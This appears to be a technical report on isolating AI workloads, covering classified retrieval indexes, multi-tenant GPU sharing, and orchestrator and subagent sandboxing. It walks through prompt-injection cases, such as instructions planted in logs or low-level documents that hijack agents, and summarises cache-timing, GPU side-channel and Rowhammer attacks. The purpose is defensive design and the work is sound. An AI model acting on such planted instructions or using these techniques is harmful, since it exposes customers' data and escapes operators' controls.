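No authority is publicly known to accept a commercial trusted execution environment (TEE) as the barrier between classification levels, and an office should plan on the assumption that none does. If a TEE could serve as that barrier, an agency could run Secret and Top Secret assistants on the same servers and save a lot of money.

DISA's separation rules for Secret data make no exception for encrypted memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft from May, describes how a TEE can keep a cloud provider's software away from an AI model and the health data it processes. But the NIST laboratory that produced the draft works only on information unrelated to national security. A patent document, *Cross-Domain Solution Architecture*, proposes a cross-domain device that combines a TEE with a component that makes data flow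 in one direction, but a patent document doesn't amount to approval for classified use. The Pentagon doesn't publish its list of approved cross-domain products, so one of them may well contain a TEE, but the approval would apply to the whole product rather than to the TEE alone.

The authorities accept some commercial technology for protecting classified data. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, for example, lets agencies protect classified data on networks and disks with two independent layers of commercial encryption. The trouble with a TEE is probably that it solves a different problem. It hides memory but doesn't control output, so an assistant can leak a Top Secret sentence in an answer to a user cleared only for Secret, and the TEE's attestation still passes. Side channels and cheap physical attacks further weaken the case for TEEs.

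### One index per level, or one index with a filter

The office can build a separate index for each classification level or use one index and filter the results by clearance. One index sounds simpler, and demand for systems that handle several levels is growing. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that automated multi-level security is a priority in the US Air Force's AI strategy.

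| | One index per level | Mixed index with a clearance filter |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the filter exposes | Documents within the user's clearance that the user has no need to know | Documents above the user's clearance |
| A stolen index exposes | Documents at that level and below | The whole archive |
| Administrators need | Clearance for the level they run | Clearance for the highest level |
| Users at lower levels connect | To their own system | Through a cross-domain solution |
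| Main cost | A model server at every level | Approval for a system that serves several levels at once |

The mixed index saves less than it seems to. It has to sit on a Top Secret system because it contains Top Secret text, so every question from a Secret user has to cross to the Top Secret network, and every answer has to cross back. The answers are free text, which is the hardest kind of transfer to check when it moves to a less classified network.

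With separate indexes, a Top Secret analyst still needs to search lower-level documents. The office should copy those documents up through a one-way link and index them again on the higher system. It should not send the analyst's question down to the Secret index, because the question can be classified too. For example, "Did the radar fail because of the jammer that we learned about in May?" would reveal the radar failure and the suspected jammer to anyone who reads the Secret system's logs.

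This duplication costs little. Suppose the office has 2 million unclassified chunks, 1 million Secret and 200,000 Top Secret. Each embedding has 1,536 numbers of 4 bytes, or 6,144 bytes. A mixed index holds 3.2 million embeddings, about 20 GB. With separate indexes, the unclassified system holds 2 million, the Secret system 3 million and the Top Secret system 3.2 million, for a total of 8.2 million, about 50 GB. The cost of storing the extra 30 GB is trivial next to that of a GPU server and cleared staff at each level.

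Separate indexes also limit prompt injection. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that even with access control, an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a low-classification document, which a more privileged user's model later retrieves. If that document reaches the Top Secret system, it may still mislead the assistant, but the assistant can't send Top Secret text back to the attacker because the link is one-way.

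Both designs depend on correct labels. If someone labels a Top Secret report as Secret, a Secret index will accept it and a clearance filter will let it through. A search tool makes the mistake worse because users can find the report without knowing where it is stored. In October 2026 the Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification to replace manual work that it blames for frequent errors. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) quotes Josh Wallin, of the Center for a New American Security, who thinks automation could reduce mislabelling but warns that mistakes might also spread faster.

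### Ten hits, seven of them forbidden

Suppose the office builds the mixed index anyway. An analyst with a Secret clearance asks about the radar, and the database returns the ten closest chunks, seven of which are Top Secret.

If the system filters after the search, it discards those seven and gives the model the remaining three. The answer will probably be poor, even though the chunks ranked eleventh to thirtieth may include several the analyst is allowed to read. The analyst may also notice that this answer cites three sources while most cite ten, and conclude that seven hidden chunks exist.

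The analyst can learn more by repeating this with other questions. A question about the radar's cooling might return nine chunks, one about its antenna eight, and one about its resistance to jamming only three. The analyst then has good reason to think that the Top Secret work concerns jamming, without having read any of it.

Filtering before the search avoids this. The database first excludes everything the analyst may not see, then finds the ten closest chunks among the rest. The analyst gets ten results for every question, as long as ten permitted chunks exist, and the model has more text to answer from.

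Some teams compromise by fetching extra chunks, filtering them and keeping the first ten. If 30% of the nearby chunks were permitted and scattered at random, fetching fifty would still leave fewer than ten about 4% of the time. But classified documents cluster around the subjects that someone wanted to hide, so the results run short on those subjects.

The worst choice is to put all ten chunks in the model's context with an instruction not to reveal the seven, because a cleverly worded question may still extract them.

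Filtering first still leaves smaller leaks. Keyword search often gives rare words more weight, and if the database counts words across the whole archive, the ranking of permitted documents depends partly on forbidden ones. Some databases also check forbidden entries while searching for permitted ones, which affects how long a search takes. A separate partition for each combination of level and compartment avoids both problems if each partition keeps its own word counts. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists two defences, Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, that suppress signals of whether a document is in the archive. It adds that protections of this general kind commonly reduce speed or search quality.

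The same problem arises within a single classification level. If seven of the ten Secret chunks retrieved belong to a programme the analyst doesn't work on, removing them after the search reveals that programme's interest in the subject. The Secret index therefore also needs to be filtered by need-to-know before the search.

The labels in an index are copies that can go out of date. An analyst who left the radar programme on Monday shouldn't still be able to search its files on Friday. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes systems that check permissions again just before the retrieved text reaches the model. This second check should almost never remove anything, so the office should investigate whenever it does. Some retrieval systems also follow links between documents, and they need to check permissions at every link because a contract the analyst is allowed to read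 may link to an assessment they aren't.

### Marking an answer that combines sources

Suppose the assistant answers from three chunks: an unclassified press release, a Confidential contract due for declassification in 2030 and a Secret test report due for declassification in 2041. Under US rules, a new document drawn from classified sources is derivatively classified and takes the highest classification level and latest declassification date of its sources. This answer is therefore Secret until 2041, and it must carry the line "Derived From: Multiple Sources" and a list of those sources.

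Each portion, ordinarily a paragraph, also needs its own mark, so the program that splits the documents should cut between paragraphs and keep each paragraph's mark with its text. If a chunk spans a Secret and an unclassified paragraph, the whole chunk should count as Secret. The model may use a fact from a classified test report but cite only an unclassified press release. The safest policy is therefore to mark the answer according to every chunk the model received, whether or not the answer cites it.

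The federal marking rules cover results that change with each database query, as an assistant's answers do. If the system can determine the correct marking, it must display it. Otherwise, it must display the highest classification level in the database and a warning that nobody may use the result as a source for classifying other documents. If an index held both press releases and Top Secret documents, this default would mark a summary of the press releases Top Secret. An analyst couldn't share the summary with a colleague on the Secret system, and would have to go back to the original documents to write anything from it.

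Software can pick the highest label, but that label may be too low. A combination of unclassified facts may be classified if it reveals something that none of them reveals alone. For example, a delivery date, a port and a ship's name might together disclose a deployment. Retrieval makes this problem more common because it gathers related facts efficiently. An official with the authority to classify information has to decide whether a combination is classified. The office can prepare by asking that official which combinations are sensitive, then sending any answer that contains one to a reviewer.

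Under the executive order, whoever applies a derivative marking should also be an identifiable person with regular training. The assistant can suggest a marking, but the analyst who turns the answer into a document is responsible for the marking. The rules allow drafts to carry simpler markings as working papers for only 180 days, so answers saved in a chat history for years will no longer qualify for the exception.

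### What a TEE adds within one level

Administrators on a Secret network have Secret clearances, but few of them need to know what is in the radar files. DISA's guide lists privileged access by the cloud provider's staff among the risks of shared clouds. Unlike the other boundaries, a TEE can protect the files from people with privileged access. The office can run the embedding model, the vector database and the model server in CVMs, with confidential GPUs where needed, encrypt the stored index and put the security office in charge of the key broker.

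The vector database must also be inside the TEE because it compares embeddings in readable form. An approved building helps protect the TEE by keeping out most people who could attempt a physical attack.

| Danger | Boundary that deals with it |
|---|---|
| Secret data reaching a lower level | Accredited separation, with approved cross-domain products for any transfer |
| A cleared colleague searching another programme's files | Access control before the search |
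| An administrator at the same level reading memory or disks | CVMs and confidential GPUs, with attestation before key release |
| A malicious file attacking the program that splits documents | A microVM for that program, with no stored credentials |

An office whose administrators are allowed to read everything on the system still needs the first two boundaries, but it can leave out the TEE. A confidential GPU would be a poor use of money while the search still filters results after retrieving them.

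## Serving several customers on shared GPUs

The procurement office can justify separate hardware for each classification level, but a company that sells AI services usually can't justify it for every customer, because many customers use only a small part of a GPU. Suppose the insurer starts selling its claims assistant to smaller insurers. It is now the operator and has to decide how much of each GPU its customers, who compete with one another, may share.

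Most of the risk depends on whether customers can run their own GPU code. Customers who can only send prompts have to attack through the model server, while those who can run code can time the GPU's caches, fill its buffers or disturb its memory.

| Arrangement | What customers share | Can they run their own GPU code? |
|---|---|---|
| One model server for all | The server program, the model and its KV cache | No |
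| Time-slicing | The whole GPU, in turns, and usually the host's driver | Yes |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | The whole GPU at the same moment, and usually the host's driver | Yes |
| Virtual GPUs (vGPU) | Compute units and caches, in turns; each customer has its own VM and share of GPU memory | Yes |
| MIG | The chip and its link to the CPU; each customer has its own compute units, cache and memory | Yes |
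| A whole GPU each | The server around the GPUs | Yes |

The rows are ordered roughly from the most shared hardware to the least. More sharing doesn't necessarily mean more danger, since customers of a single model server share almost everything but have the fewest ways to attack each other.

### One model server and its cache

Every prompt to the insurer's assistant begins with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. The model server computes the KV cache for those tokens once and reuses it whenever another prompt starts with the same text. This saves a lot of computation, and the answer starts sooner. The server reuses the cache only up to the first token that differs.

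That time saving can reveal another customer's prompt. Suppose a clerk at one insurer has just submitted a letter that begins "Re: Helen Marsh, lumbar surgery". A rival sends the same instructions followed by "Re: Helen Marsh" and measures how long the first word of the answer takes to arrive. If it arrives unusually quickly, that suggests someone has recently sent that name. The rival can then guess the next few words. This is easier with standard letters because the rival only has to guess what fills the blanks.

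The differences are small. If the server reads 10,000 tokens per second and reuses its cache in blocks of 16 tokens, each correctly guessed block saves 1.6 milliseconds. The rival can't just repeat a guess to get a cleaner measurement, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache too.

Researchers have still made such attacks work. *Mirage* (2026) describes three. EarlyBird and InputSnatch recover prompts from differences in response time, and PromptPeek tries possible continuations and watches how the cache behaves. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports that these attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against unprotected installations of vLLM and SGLang, depending on cache design and prompt structure.

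The defence is to keep a separate cache for each customer. vLLM labels each cached block with a hash that also depends on the block before it, so a different value at the start changes every later label. Addagada computes such a value, called a salt, from a secret key and the customer's identity. Two customers who send identical text then get different labels, and neither can reuse the other's cache. The insurer's gateway should add the salt after it checks the login, so that no customer can choose another customer's salt.

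With separate caches, the server stores the common instructions once per customer. In the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, 2,000 tokens of instructions take about 655 MB. Storing them separately for twenty customers would take about 13 GB, which is enough memory for five conversations of 8,000 tokens. Each customer's first prompt is also slower because the server has to process the instructions again.

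Addagada reduces this loss by adding the salt only where the prompts start to differ. Everyone can then share the instructions, and he estimates that the server keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. However, the operator has to know exactly where the common text ends. If one customer's private claims template falls in the shared part, competitors can probe for it. SafeKV, another design that *Mirage* describes, tries to detect private text automatically, so its protection depends partly on how accurately it does so.

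*Isonomy* (2026) claims to isolate every request at nearly the throughput of full sharing. With only twenty customers, the insurer can simply give each one its own cache and accept the loss of 13 GB. Delaying the first word to hide the time saved is a weaker choice because an attacker can also time the rest of the answer as it arrives.

### Time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service

Customers who bring their own models or programs can't share a model server. The simplest alternative is time-slicing, the default on NVIDIA GPUs, in which programs take turns using the GPU. Page tables, which map each program's addresses to physical memory, prevent programs from accessing each other's data. According to NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads*, time-slicing provides no hardware isolation. A program that runs out of memory may disrupt the others,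 and a busy one can slow them down.

A program can also learn about its neighbour from the length of the neighbour's turns. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) found that a turn lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds. On an RTX 3080, the attack program runs an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds, too long to finish in one turn. The GPU runs the loop for 2.1 milliseconds, switches to the victim, and then returns to run the remaining 0.4 milliseconds.

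The attacker times the whole loop with CUDA functions that need no special privileges. If it takes 3.2 milliseconds, subtracting 2.5 for the loop itself and about 0.2 for overhead leaves about 0.5 milliseconds, which is how long the victim's turn lasted. Thousands of these measurements show how the victim uses the GPU over time.

Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise these patterns. It identified which of 20 image-recognition models a victim was training with an average F1 score of 94.4% across three consumer cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090. It did almost as well when the victim used training images the attacker had never seen. In a second test, it identified which of 200 websites a victim had opened in Chrome 92.1% of the time.

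Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With one to three extra programs, the average F1 score was 85.9% if the attacker had practised under the same load, but it fell to as low as 50.2% if the load had changed since the practice runs.

The attack reveals which known model is running but not the data inside it. Kim and colleagues tested it on training, which repeats the same steps many times, so their results don't show how well it would work on a language model answering varied prompts. They suggest giving all programs equal turns as a defence but report no test of it. They also recommend MIG, which stops an attacker in one instance from seeing turns in another, although *Behind Bars* has since found a different timing leak between instances.

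NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run at the same time in one GPU context, the working state that a GPU normally keeps separately for each program. Recent versions give each program its own address space, but NVIDIA warns that a fatal error in one program can spread to the others and may force a GPU reset. A malicious customer could therefore crash other customers' programs. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, give a limit of 48 programs and recommend MPS for trusted workloads.

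In Kim and colleagues' tests, two compute programs no longer took turns on the GPU under MPS, so the attack would not detect a neighbour's model server. Graphics programs can't use MPS, so they still take turns with everything else. The website attack therefore worked just as well with MPS on, at 93.6%.

### Virtual GPUs

With NVIDIA's vGPU software, a manager in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine (VM) a fixed part of the GPU's memory, and the VMs take turns using the compute units. Each customer has its own kernel and GPU driver, so customers don't share the host driver that makes time-slicing between containers risky. Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all rent out such VMs.

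The VMs still share the GPU's address-translation buffers (TLBs), which also leaked information between MIG instances on the A100. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (NDSS 2026), Jin, Guo and Zhang used these buffers to spy on another VM. The attacker fills the last and largest buffer during its own turn, then times accesses to the same addresses in its next turn to see which entries the victim pushed out.

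Filling the buffer was the hard part. On the A10, a popular GPU for this service, the buffer has 256 sets of 8 entries. CUDA allocates memory in 2 MB pages, and each entry covers 16 pages, or 32 MB. An attacker would therefore need 256 × 8 × 32 MB = 64 GB of memory to fill the buffer, but a typical A10 virtual GPU has only 4 to 12 GB. Jin and colleagues found that memory allocated through Vulkan, a graphics interface, comes in 64 KB pages and keeps that page size when a CUDA program uses it. Each entry then covers only 1 MB, so 2 GB is enough.

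The attack identified websites open on another customer's virtual desktop with up to 91% accuracy. It also revealed hidden opponents in the game Counter-Strike 2. Jin and colleagues chose graphics workloads because people often rent virtual GPUs for desktops and games. That choice leaves the risk to a language model less clear. The buffer is part of the GPU, so giving each customer a separate kernel doesn't stop the leak.

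NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug but said that newer GPUs would isolate these buffers better. An operator that uses vGPU should ask for evidence of that improvement on the GPU it plans to buy.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker change data instead of just observing activity. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in long rows of cells. If a program activates one row often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Flipping the right bit in a page table can give the attacker access to someone else's memory.

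Researchers first did this on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025, and the attacks improved greatly within about a year. The table uses flip counts compiled in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) for the RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out.

| Attack | Bit flips per GB on an A6000 | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Reduced a model's accuracy |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Read and changed other users' GPU memory, then took over the host |
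| GDDRHammer | 758 | Read and changed all of the host's memory |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the host with error correction on |

*GPUHammer* (2025) found only eight bit flips across four memory banks of a single card. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, then tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable.

GPUBreach shows the risk to customers who share a GPU by time-slicing. The attack stole secret keys from a program using NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library and leaked a language model's weights. It also changed a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's mathematics libraries, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition and other models from as much as 80% to zero.

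One defence is the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer and a similar attack, GeForge, work only when the IOMMU is off, which is a common default. GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to change and that the host's driver trusted.

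NVIDIA's main advice had been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the GPU repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. ECC stopped the earlier attacks, but it slows the GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that left it off by default.

GPUThor defeats ECC by causing far more bit flips, so several sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. The memory detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, so earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows. Lin and colleagues worked out when these refreshes happen and, between them, concentrated on the rows that mattered. They also spread their requests across groups of GPU threads, because the GPU would otherwise have merged repeated requests into one.

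With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. Each crash required a reset, which can take a cloud provider about 20 minutes. In a single-tenant test, the team also took control of the host. After four days of preparation, the final attack took less than two minutes. One method worked even with the IOMMU on. It relied on three bit flips in the same place, which ECC treated as a single error and corrected wrongly.

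The type of memory matters. Lin and colleagues flipped bits on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all from NVIDIA's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. They found no flips on the A10, L4, L40 or newer workstation cards they tested, although these also use GDDR6. They also found none on the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X, or the A30, which has HBM2. *GPUHammer* had found none on an A100 with HBM2e, the type of stacked memory common in data-centre GPUs.

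These negative results are encouraging but don't prove that the other cards are safe. The A6000 itself seemed fairly resistant in 2025, and researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU.

NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. It now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters more, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, according to OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November as the release date for the exploit code, so operators should assume that attackers have it.

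Giving each customer a whole GPU isn't enough to isolate customers who run containers on the same host, because an attacker can get from their own GPU to the host and then to the other customers. Attaching each GPU to its customer's VM is safer here too, because the IOMMU then confines the GPU to that VM's memory.

### What sharing saves

NVIDIA compared time-slicing with MIG on a voice assistant that used a speech recognition model, a language model to write the reply and a text-to-speech model. Both methods reduced the number of A100 GPUs from three to two by putting the two speech models on one GPU, while the language model kept a GPU to itself. With 50 simultaneous users, the assistant handled 1.00 request per second per GPU with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing.

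Suppose the insurer offers a similar voice service and expects 12 requests per second at its busiest. With MIG it needs 12 / 1.00 = 12 GPUs. With time-slicing it needs 12 / 0.76 = 15.8, so 16. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU per hour, 12 GPUs cost about $210,000 a year and 16 cost about $280,000. (NVIDIA describes the difference as a 32% reduction in throughput, but going from 1.00 to 0.76 is a 24% reduction. MIG's throughput is 32% higher than time-slicing's.)

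The result may not apply to other workloads. Time-slicing produced speech slightly faster, averaging 145 milliseconds against 168 with MIG. It also lets a busy program use time that other programs don't need, while the compute units of an idle MIG instance go unused. Customers who are busy at different hours might therefore get more from time-slicing.

NVIDIA's test also doesn't show how many extra GPUs it takes to separate customers. MIG separated two speech models in the same service, and the figure of 12 GPUs assumes that all customers send their requests to the same models. A customer with its own GPUs would need at least two, one for the language model and one for the speech models. Such a pair handles two requests per second with MIG. The table divides the same 12 requests per second equally among different numbers of customers.

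| Customers | Requests per second from each | GPUs if all share | GPUs if each has its own | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 12 | None |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 24 | $210,000 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 12 | 48 | $631,000 |

Large customers can have their own GPUs at little or no extra cost because they would fill them anyway. Separate GPUs raise the yearly cost for each of 24 small customers from about $8,800 to $35,000. The insurer could offer them at that price and let customers decide whether the protection is worth it.

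Sharing saves the most when the models are small and belong to one organisation. *NVIDIA Run:ai Doubles GPU Utilization AI Inference*, from Blockchain News, reports an NVIDIA test in which three models that had each occupied an H100 ran on about one and a half H100s, and each kept 91–100% of its throughput. *Reduce ASR inference costs by 75% with NVIDIA MPS on Amazon EC2*, an AWS post reproduced by HKU SPACE, describes using MPS to cut a speech-recognition service from 16 machines to 4. Both results come from vendors, but the savings are plausible because one speech request used only 15–20% of the GPU's compute units.

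### Departments, vetted firms and anonymous buyers

The right amount of sharing depends on how likely a customer is to attack and what it would lose if caught. An employee could lose a job, and a firm under contract could lose its reputation and face a lawsuit. An anonymous buyer may lose only an account, and can keep renting machines until one shares a GPU with the intended victim.

| Customer | Sends only prompts | Runs its own GPU code |
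|---|---|---|
| Departments of one organisation | One model server, with separate caches where departments may not see each other's data | Time-slicing or MPS for development, MIG for production |
| Vetted firms | One model server, with a separate cache for each firm | A VM and a MIG instance each; a whole GPU each if they compete or their usage patterns are sensitive |
| Anonymous buyers | One model server, with a separate cache for each account and limits on rapid guessing | A VM and a whole data-centre GPU each, with ECC and the IOMMU on |

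Departments that run their own code on an Ampere workstation card need to take more care, because one compromised program could use Rowhammer to take over the host. Those cards should run only code the organisation has reviewed, and have ECC and the IOMMU turned on.

Vetted firms that need graphics may have to use vGPU, since MIG on the A100 and H100 doesn't support graphics programs. vGPU is reasonable for ordinary office desktops, but a firm that handles medical records or trading plans should have its own GPU. Any customer that doesn't trust the operator needs a whole confidential GPU, even if it trusts every other customer.

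The insurer's customers send only prompts, and the insurer knows who they are, so one model server with a separate cache for each company is a good fit. If a customer starts reselling access to the public, the insurer should treat it as an anonymous buyer and ask for a separate cache for each of the reseller's users. Otherwise, those users could probe one another's prompts through the cache they share.

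## Isolating an orchestrator agent and its subagents

The insurer's customers share a GPU but do separate work. Agents working on the same task are harder to isolate because they have to exchange instructions and results.

Suppose an online shop's checkout stops working and an engineer asks an orchestrator agent to find out why. The orchestrator sends one subagent to read performance metrics, another to search the application's logs and a third to look for similar incidents in the company's records. Each returns a short report, and the orchestrator combines them into a diagnosis.

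### How the two differ

A subagent has a narrow task and often finishes within minutes, but it may read the least trusted text. The log subagent, for example, reads whatever customers typed into the checkout page, and an attacker can type instructions there. However, it needs very little access, and the agent platform can delete its sandbox as soon as it reports back.

The orchestrator runs for the whole investigation and receives results from every subagent, so text from one source can affect the instructions it gives other subagents. It also chooses which subagents to start, so an attacker who hijacks it can use the subagents' access without their passwords.

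In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes a programming session in which checking on a running subagent copied its full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context, where it stayed. Garg worried that the extra text would distract the model. Copying a transcript is also a security problem, because it brings in any untrusted text the subagent has read. In the same session, a subagent ran a command that temporarily removes unsaved changes from a shared code folder while others were writing there. Nothing broke, but giving each subagent its own copy of the code would have removed the risk.

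### One sandbox with credentials for three systems

The checkout outage example comes from a design Red Hat published in July 2026. The design starts with one agent in one sandbox. The agent holds credentials for Prometheus (metrics), Loki (logs) and Confluence (incident records), and the sandbox has to allow connections to all three. An attacker who plants an instruction in a log entry could therefore make the agent search the company's internal documents.

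Splitting the work among three agents in the same container doesn't solve this, because they would share a network policy and an agent could find credentials and data left by the previous one. Red Hat instead gave each subagent its own sandbox.

| Subagent | What its sandbox can reach | What it reported in the demo |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Prometheus and a local model server | 12.4% of requests were failing, and the slowest responses took 12 times as long as usual |
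| Logs | Loki and the model server | One error had occurred 3,400 times since 14:31, just after a new software version went live |
| Incident records | Read-only files and the model server | A similar failure in March came from a fault in a new version |

The orchestrator was Claude, running in Anthropic's cloud, and the subagents used a small model on the company's own cluster. A script created each sandbox, set its network rules, collected the report and deleted the sandbox. Claude received the reports but had no network route to the three systems. Red Hat ran real sandboxes with simulated data, so the demo shows that the separation works but not how well the agents would diagnose a real outage.

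Information can still leave the cluster in the orchestrator's instructions. Red Hat gives the example of a request to search the logs for a named customer's email address, and recommends specifying a time period instead. In the demo, Claude runs the script that starts subagents through a general command-line tool, so a hijacked orchestrator could try other commands, including ones that change the network rules. A production version should give Claude a tool that accepts only a subagent's name and a task.

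### The orchestrator agent and the agent platform

People use "orchestrator" for both a model that plans work (the orchestrator agent) and the software that starts agents (the agent platform). Prompt injection can hijack the model, so the platform, which is ordinary code, should hold the credentials and enforce the policy. If the orchestrator agent sets its subagents' permissions, anyone who hijacks it can remove the limits on them.

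Omega, the research system that runs many agents inside one CVM, uses hardware to separate an orchestrator from its subagents. AMD's SEV-SNP processors can divide a CVM into privilege levels, with level 0 the highest. Software at a lower level can't access memory that a higher level has closed to it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* assigns the levels as follows.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
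|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Sets memory permissions for the lower levels and protects the start-up measurements |
| 1 | Agent platform, including code that Omega calls the "agent orchestrator" | Starts agents, checks their messages against policy, and controls storage, network and GPU access |
| 2 | Every agent, and the model server | Does the model-driven work, including planning |

Omega's "agent orchestrator" is therefore part of the platform. The model-driven planner is called the coordinator, and it runs at level 2 with the agents it directs. A hijacked coordinator can send any request, but it can't change the policy the platform applies to its requests.

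The prototype the researchers tested did not yet have these hardware levels. They separately measured the overhead of switching between levels and estimated that it would add at most 0.03% to task time. The performance results are therefore fairly reliable, but nobody has yet shown that the complete separation withstands an attack.

### One delegation through Omega

In the researchers' example, a user wants a financial analysis. The policy lets the coordinator use one market-data tool and contact one subagent, an analyst.

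1. The user checks an attestation report covering the CVM, the confidential GPU and the platform, then agrees on an encryption key with Omega. This happens only once.
2. The user sends the request with a policy and a new random number for the final report to include.
3. The coordinator fetches the market data and asks to send it to the analyst. The platform intercepts the message and checks its destination. A policy can also restrict which functions an agent calls, with what arguments and how many times.
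4. If the policy allows the message, the platform delivers it through shared memory inside the CVM. Otherwise, the coordinator receives an error.
5. The analyst writes its analysis using the model server and returns it. The coordinator adds the reply to its context and writes the final answer.
6. The platform measures the request, policy and answer. It combines these with stored measurements of the agents and models, and sends the user a new report with the answer and a log of what the agents did.

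Reusing stored measurements saves a lot of time. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and an agent 1.6, but attesting a new request and answer adds only about 0.2 seconds. Each policy check takes about 40 milliseconds, while the model takes about 1.7 seconds to respond.

The researchers tested Omega's policies against five kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without the policies and never with them, although one of the five defences relied on asking the user for confirmation. The researchers wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop, so the test shows that Omega enforces its rules, but an ordinary team might not think of the right rules in advance. Even when the policies block an attack, the agent may still fail at its task. The strongest model tested made the correct tool call 99% of the time with no malicious text in its context, but 81%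 of the time with malicious text and the policies on.

### One CVM for all the agents, or one for each

Giving every agent its own CVM would keep agents apart without relying on shared platform code, but it is slow.

| | One CVM per agent | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start an agent | About 18 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Limit on one host | About 500 CVMs, and so about 500 agents | Many agents share one CVM |
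| 99th-percentile scheduling delay | 38 seconds, or 22.5 times that of containers | Close to that of containers |

The scheduling delay is how long a request waits for its agent. The figures come from a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 machines, based on 12 hours of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud. The median delay with separate CVMs was 1.8 seconds, so most users would hardly notice. But an orchestrator often has to wait for its slowest subagent. If it starts ten, and each independently has a 1% chance of waiting 38 seconds or more, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

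Omega's agents all depend on the same level 1 code, so a flaw there could expose every agent in the CVM. Forough and colleagues also point out that AMD hardware encrypts each CVM with a different key, so separate CVMs can't share protected memory and have to encrypt the messages they exchange.

Arm's newer design for confidential computing can support such sharing. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, used it to put an agent, its model and each outside application in separate attested CVMs. The system took less than 5.15% longer to run than ordinary processes. They used a prototype board because no commercial hardware supported the design, and they designed the system for personal devices that run only a few components. A company with three long-running confidential agents could reasonably give each its own CVM today, but a service that starts thousands of short-lived agents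 would need something more like Omega.

Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. Excluding physical attacks is a limitation, since TEE.fail physically extracted signing keys from AMD's newest server chips. Omega also assumes that a component keeps behaving as expected once it has passed its checks. A hijacked agent still passes them, so only the policy limits what it can do.

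### Child runtimes with fixed ceilings

OpenShell, the open-source NVIDIA software that Red Hat used for its sandboxes, is meant to contain agents and doesn't hide their memory from the operator. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* explains that a supervisor program starts each agent as a restricted process and sends its network traffic through a policy check. File and process restrictions stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox, but network rules and credentials can change while the agent runs. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can also let an agent read data through a service but block it from writing.

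When an orchestrator delegates work, each subagent gets a child runtime, a sandbox that limits its permissions. The orchestrator runs under its own policy. NVIDIA summarises the principle as "Above proposes; below decides", meaning that models and agents can request access, but only the layers below them can grant it.

One way to set a ceiling is to require that a subagent's permissions form a subset of its parent's:

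*P*(subagent) ⊆ *P*(parent)

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can read and write in a mailbox. To analyze one document, it delegates to a subagent that may read that document but not write to the mailbox. Even if the document hijacks the subagent, the subagent can't send an email. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, adds a limit on how many times agents can delegate onwards. Cancelling a parent's credential also cancels those of all its descendants, so an administrator can stop a whole chain at once.

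The subset rule limits a hijacked subagent much better than a hijacked orchestrator. If subagents can get permissions only from their parent, the checkout orchestrator needs its own access to metrics, logs and incident records in order to delegate it. An attacker who hijacks the orchestrator could then start a subagent with access to all three. Red Hat set out to solve this problem with a design in which the platform keeps a fixed list of subagents and their permissions, and the orchestrator has no access to the three systems. A team can use a fixed list for the subagents that an orchestrator starts, and the subset rule for any that those subagents start.

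*How OpenShell Works* doesn't describe how a child runtime gets its ceiling, so a team should test this before relying on it. In the test, the orchestrator requests a subagent with access beyond its limit, and OpenShell should refuse. NVIDIA also offers a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a set of permissions stays within a boundary the operator has set. If the permissions exceed the boundary, the prover identifies an action that would cross it.

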